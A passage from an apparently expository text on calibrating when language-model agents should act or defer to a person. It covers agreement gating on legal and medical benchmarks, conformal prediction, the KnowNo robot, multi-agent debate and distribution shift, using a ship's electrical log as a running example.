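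In the log example, β = 6%, σ = 0 and δ = 0.45. For two calls, the bound puts the error rate between 3.8% and 50.5%, which is correct but too wide to be useful. For 20 calls, it puts the rate between 6.00% and 6.03%. But a designer must know β to apply the bound, and Li and colleagues point out that two calls per query are not enough to estimate β separately from σ, or to show that the slips are independent.

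### Five models on the same legal questions

Li and colleagues ran their 240 multi-step legal questions with five models. The table gives accuracy over all cases, except in the last column:

| Model | Better of two methods without a solver | Solver, one extraction | Solver, two that agree | Wrong answers given with two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K3 | 87.9% | 98.8% | 97.1% | 0 |
| K2.6 | 88.3% | 96.3% | 94.2% | 1 |
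| GLM-5.2 | 92.9% | 96.2% | 92.9% | 2 |
| DeepSeek | 84.6% | 83.3% | 76.7% | 36 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 90.0% | 84.6% | 82.1% | 27 |

Compared with the better solver-free method, the gated system gained about nine points with K3 and six with K2.6, broke even with GLM-5.2, and lost 7.9 points each with DeepSeek and Qwen. The paper classifies the first three models as making mostly independent errors and the last two as making mostly shared errors.

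The last column supports the explanation. If DeepSeek's mistakes had been independent, its two extractions would have agreed on a wrong answer about 7 times in 240, given its error rate with one extraction, but they did so 36 times. With DeepSeek, the system withheld 8% of the answers, and 83.6% of the rest were correct, which is no better than the plain method.

However, the 7.9 points combine the effect of the solver with the effect of the gate. Most of Qwen's loss already appeared with a single extraction, which suggests that it was bad at translating the stories into facts, whereas most of DeepSeek's loss came from requiring agreement. Li and colleagues also classified the models after seeing these results, so a designer would need to classify a model on separate test cases before deciding how to use it.

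### Fallbacks and the price of a second call

A question can still be answered after an abstention. In the medical test, Li and colleagues passed each unanswered question back to the same model, which answered it directly with the calculator's formula in its prompt.

| | Seed: right | Seed: wrong | DeepSeek: right | DeepSeek: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers from two agreeing extractions | 797 | 61 | 698 | 35 |
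| Fallback answers | 194 | 48 | 296 | 71 |
| Total of 1,100 | 991 | 109 | 994 | 106 |

With the fallback, Seed's accuracy over all cases was 90.1%, up from 72.5%, and DeepSeek's was 90.4%, up from 63.5%. Answering every question directly gave 76.2% for Seed and 85.5% for DeepSeek. But about one in five fallback answers was wrong, compared with about one in fourteen of Seed's checked answers and one in twenty of DeepSeek's, and the number of wrong answers from DeepSeek tripled. A system with such a fallback should label checked and fallback answers differently, as Li and colleagues recommend. On the ship, the model's direct answer is a reasonable fallback for a question about spare parts, but not for one about whether a panel is live.

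Their rule for deciding whether a second call is worthwhile prices each outcome. Let c_W be the cost of a wrong answer, c_A the cost of an abstention and c_T the cost of a token. On the 240 legal questions with K3, the second call removed 2 wrong answers, added 6 abstentions and used 145,422 more tokens, so it was worth making if

2c_W > 6c_A + 145,422c_T

The extra tokens would cost about 73 cents in total at $5 per million tokens. If that cost is negligible, the second call is worth making when a wrong answer is more than three times as bad as an abstention. The same calculation gives a threshold of 2.6 for Seed and 3.4 for DeepSeek on the medical questions, and 2.75 for Seed and 1.8 for DeepSeek for the source recheck on contracts, described earlier.

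The ratio for an error about a live panel is far above all of these. But the rule only determines whether a second call is better than none, so an agent that passes may still make far too many errors. The threshold for K3 is also uncertain, because it depends on a difference of only two wrong answers.

### Conformal prediction

Instead of counting votes, an agent can use the model's confidence, which is the probability it gives to each option. These probabilities are often too high or too low. Conformal prediction sets a threshold for them from past cases with known answers. For the ship's log, it would work as follows:

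1. **Collect calibration cases.** Take 199 past log entries. For each, an electrician picks the correct reading from a list of options, such as "the panel is off" and "a shutdown is planned".
2. **Score them.** The score of an entry is 1 minus the probability that the language model gave to the correct option. A high score means that the model thought the right answer unlikely.
3. **Find the threshold.** Choose an error target ε and sort the n scores from lowest to highest. The threshold q is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. With 199 cases and a target of 10%, this is 200 × 0.9, so q is the 180th smallest score.
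4. **Keep the plausible options.** For a new entry, keep every option whose probability is at least 1 − q.
5. **Act or refer.** If exactly one option remains, the agent uses it. Otherwise it refers the entry to a person.

The set of options kept in step 4 contains the correct one with a probability of at least 90%. If the new entry comes from the same source as the 199 old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 200 positions when all the scores are ranked. The correct option passes the threshold if that score is among the lowest 180, which has a probability of 180/200. Statisticians call this a coverage guarantee, but it is unrelated to coverage in the sense of how often the agent answers.

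The proof does not depend on how good the model is. A poor model produces a high threshold and long lists of options, so the agent refers more cases to people.

Suppose q is 0.70, so that the agent keeps options with a probability of at least 0.30:

| New log entry | "The panel is off" | "A shutdown is planned" | Options kept | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Panel 5 locked out and tested dead" | 0.95 | 0.03 | the first | the agent records it, correctly |
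| "Panel 3 was due to be de-energised at noon" | 0.44 | 0.51 | both | the agent refers it to an electrician |
| "Panel 8 off from noon, per schedule" | 0.88 | 0.09 | the first | the agent records a falsehood if the shutdown was late |

The third entry causes a silent error, and the guarantee allows such cases in up to 10% of all entries. It does not limit errors to 10% of the entries on which the agent acts alone. If the agent acts alone on 400 of 1,000 entries, and the correct option is missing from 100 sets, all 100 could be among those 400, which would make a quarter of its unassisted readings wrong. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) draws the same distinction and argues that it is more useful to bound the error rate among answered cases. That is surely right for the ship, where the crew can see when the agent has acted and wants to know how far to trust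 it.

### KnowNo: a robot that requests help

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applies this method to robots that plan with a language model. Its system, KnowNo, has the model write four possible next steps and adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The options are labelled A to E, and the model gives a probability to each letter. This avoids comparing the probabilities of whole sentences, which depend heavily on length. If a person wants a bowl put in the microwave and the counter holds a plastic bowl and a metal one, both options may pass the threshold, and the robot then asks the person to choose.

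The researchers calibrated KnowNo on 400 examples, which took 1.5 to 4 hours to label. Because a calibration set can be unrepresentative by chance, they also made the threshold somewhat stricter than the basic method requires. With 199 cases and a 10% error target, for instance, the true rate at which the prediction set contains the right option typically varies by about two points around 90%. The stricter threshold meets the target for 99% of the calibration sets one might draw.

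KnowNo was compared on real robots with Simple Set, which adds options in order of confidence until their combined confidence reaches a threshold. The threshold was tuned so that both methods would choose the right plan equally often.

| Task and method | Target | Right plan | Task completed | Trials with a request for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food, no help | – | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Sorting food, Simple Set | – | 76% | 72% | 100% |
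| Sorting food, KnowNo | 75% | 76% | 74% | 92% |
| Kitchen tasks, no help | – | 62% | 51% | 0% |
| Kitchen tasks, Simple Set | – | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Kitchen tasks, KnowNo | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% |

KnowNo met its targets for choosing the right plan, but in the kitchen it completed only 76% of tasks against a target of 85%, because its guarantee assumes that the robot can carry out the plan it chooses. The guarantee also assumes that the text given to the model lists the objects correctly and that the person answers truthfully. Much of the success came from human help, which the robot needed in nearly every food-sorting trial. Replacing Google's PaLM 2 with GPT-3.5, which had a strong bias towards options D and E, raised the share of kitchen tasks that needed help from 67% to 86%, but the rate of choosing the right plan stayed at 87%.

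The basic proof does not cover plans with several steps, because each action changes what the robot meets next. Ren and colleagues solve this by treating a whole run as one case. They define the run's confidence as the lowest probability the model gave to a correct option at any step, and calculate the threshold from these run-level figures. During a new run, the robot applies the same threshold at every step. The lowest probability passes the threshold exactly when all of them do, so the 75% target for sorting food applied to the entire run rather than to each step.

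Oruganti and colleagues, whose HARMONIC experiment put language models in charge of a robot, object that the model in KnowNo never reasons about what it knows, since an external layer only detects when the model's probabilities are spread out. The description is fair, but this design is partly a strength, because the guarantee would be much less useful if it depended on the model's insight into itself. The objection is stronger when knowledge is missing. KnowNo can ask for a choice between two thermostats, but it cannot represent that it does not know what a thermostat looks like.

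### Successors for language-model agents

*From Debate to Decision* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) applied conformal prediction to groups of models. Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B debated multiple-choice questions for four rounds, each giving a probability for every option. The system averaged the probabilities, kept the options that passed a calibrated threshold, and acted only when exactly one option remained.

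Of the questions on which the models first disagreed, 24% ended with all three choosing the same wrong answer after debate. With a 5% error target, the threshold flagged for review 82% of the 586 unanimous wrong answers and 32% of the 3,434 unanimous right ones. These figures imply that roughly 4% of the unanimous answers left unflagged were wrong, compared with 15% of all unanimous answers.

A simpler rule did almost as well. Flagging every question on which the top option had an average probability below 95% caught 79% of the wrong answers, but also flagged 27% of the right ones. Conformal prediction adds the guarantee and a short list of options for the reviewer. The guarantee covers only a round chosen in advance, because a system that stops at the first round that leaves a single option has several chances to stop on a wrong one. *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with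 Local Reliability Bounds* (2026) describes a method for such flexible stopping, with an explicit budget for wrong actions.

In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) show that when an agent takes many steps, accurate confidence at each step does not give accurate confidence in the whole run. For example, a two-step run whose steps are each right 90% of the time succeeds 90% of the time if the mistakes always coincide, 81% if they are independent and 80% if they never coincide. In recorded runs of up to 50 steps, Lin and colleagues found that the agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number. The agents became overconfident in the later steps, but averaging over whole runs hid this.

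KnowNo's solution needs every step's scores on the same calibration runs. If different suppliers built the steps, a designer may have only a separate guarantee for each. The union bound from the last section still works, but the designer must divide the error target among the steps. With a 10% target and three steps, each step gets 3.3%, so the agent refers many more cases. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (Li, 2026) tested this on a two-step system that classifies network traffic and then identifies the type of attack. Both steps' sets contained the right option 92.7% of the time on average, against a target of 90%.

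### When new cases stop resembling the old ones

All these guarantees require new cases to be statistically indistinguishable from the calibration cases. A knowledge-based agent can break this condition in several ordinary ways.

**The knowledge base grows.** If the ship gets new switchboards and the designer adds predicates for them, the model divides its probability among more options, and the log contains wording that none of the 199 calibration entries had. If the agent writes some of the log, its decisions also change what it reads later. A threshold can transfer badly to new data. In Li's network experiment, when the classifier moved to traffic from a different source, its sets missed the right answer 100% of the time, even where its top choice was still correct in up to 78% of cases. The failure was easy to notice because nearly all the sets were empty.

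**The model changes.** The threshold is set for one model's probabilities. A new version may make fewer mistakes but give them a probability of 0.99, so that they pass the old threshold. Changing a model's settings can also matter. Althoubi found that a high probability could predict a right answer with reasoning off and a wrong answer with reasoning on. Recalibrating after an update takes fairly little work, since the electrician's 199 correct readings are still valid and only the model's scores need computing again. However, a company that uses a model through an online service may not know when the model has changed.

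The guarantee applies to cases drawn at random, not to cases that someone has selected. If a technician in a hurry rewords a request until the agent stops referring it to the electrician, the technician is selecting the cases in which the threshold fails, even without bad intent. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (Hu and Su, 2026) reports that sets calibrated to contain the right answer 90% of the time did so only 74% of the time when the context differed from calibration, and far less often for one group of questions.

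A designer can detect some of these changes by tracking how often the agent's sets are empty or contain several options. But a model that becomes confidently wrong produces more sets with a single option, which looks like an improvement. To detect that, somebody has to keep checking a random sample of the entries that the agent handled alone.

### Rare errors and average rates

Even if conditions stay the same, a low average error rate does not limit the harm from rare errors. Suppose the agent reads 10,000 log entries a year, and 100 of them determine whether a technician may touch a panel. An error rate of 1% allows 100 mistakes. The rate is the same whether the agent misreads 100 entries about spare parts and paint or all 100 entries about touching panels.

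The debate experiment shows that an average can conceal large differences between subjects. In law, the system referred 94% of the questions to a person. In mathematics, the models were wrong only about 5% of the time, so the system could meet its 5% target while referring almost nothing, and the threshold caught just 11% of the unanimous wrong answers. The system met its target, or very nearly, in both subjects, but it would have given little protection to a user who relied on it to catch mistakes in mathematics.

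The natural remedy is to calibrate separately for the dangerous entries with a much stricter error target, but this soon requires too much data. With n calibration cases, the smallest error target that conformal prediction can support is 1/(n + 1). For any smaller target, step 3 requires a score beyond the last one on the list, so the agent has to keep every option and refer every case. The 199 entries can support a target of 0.5% at best. A target of one error in 10,000 would require at least 9,999 past entries about dangerous panels, each with a reading that an electrician had confirmed, whereas the crew could test panel 3 with a meter in a few minutes.
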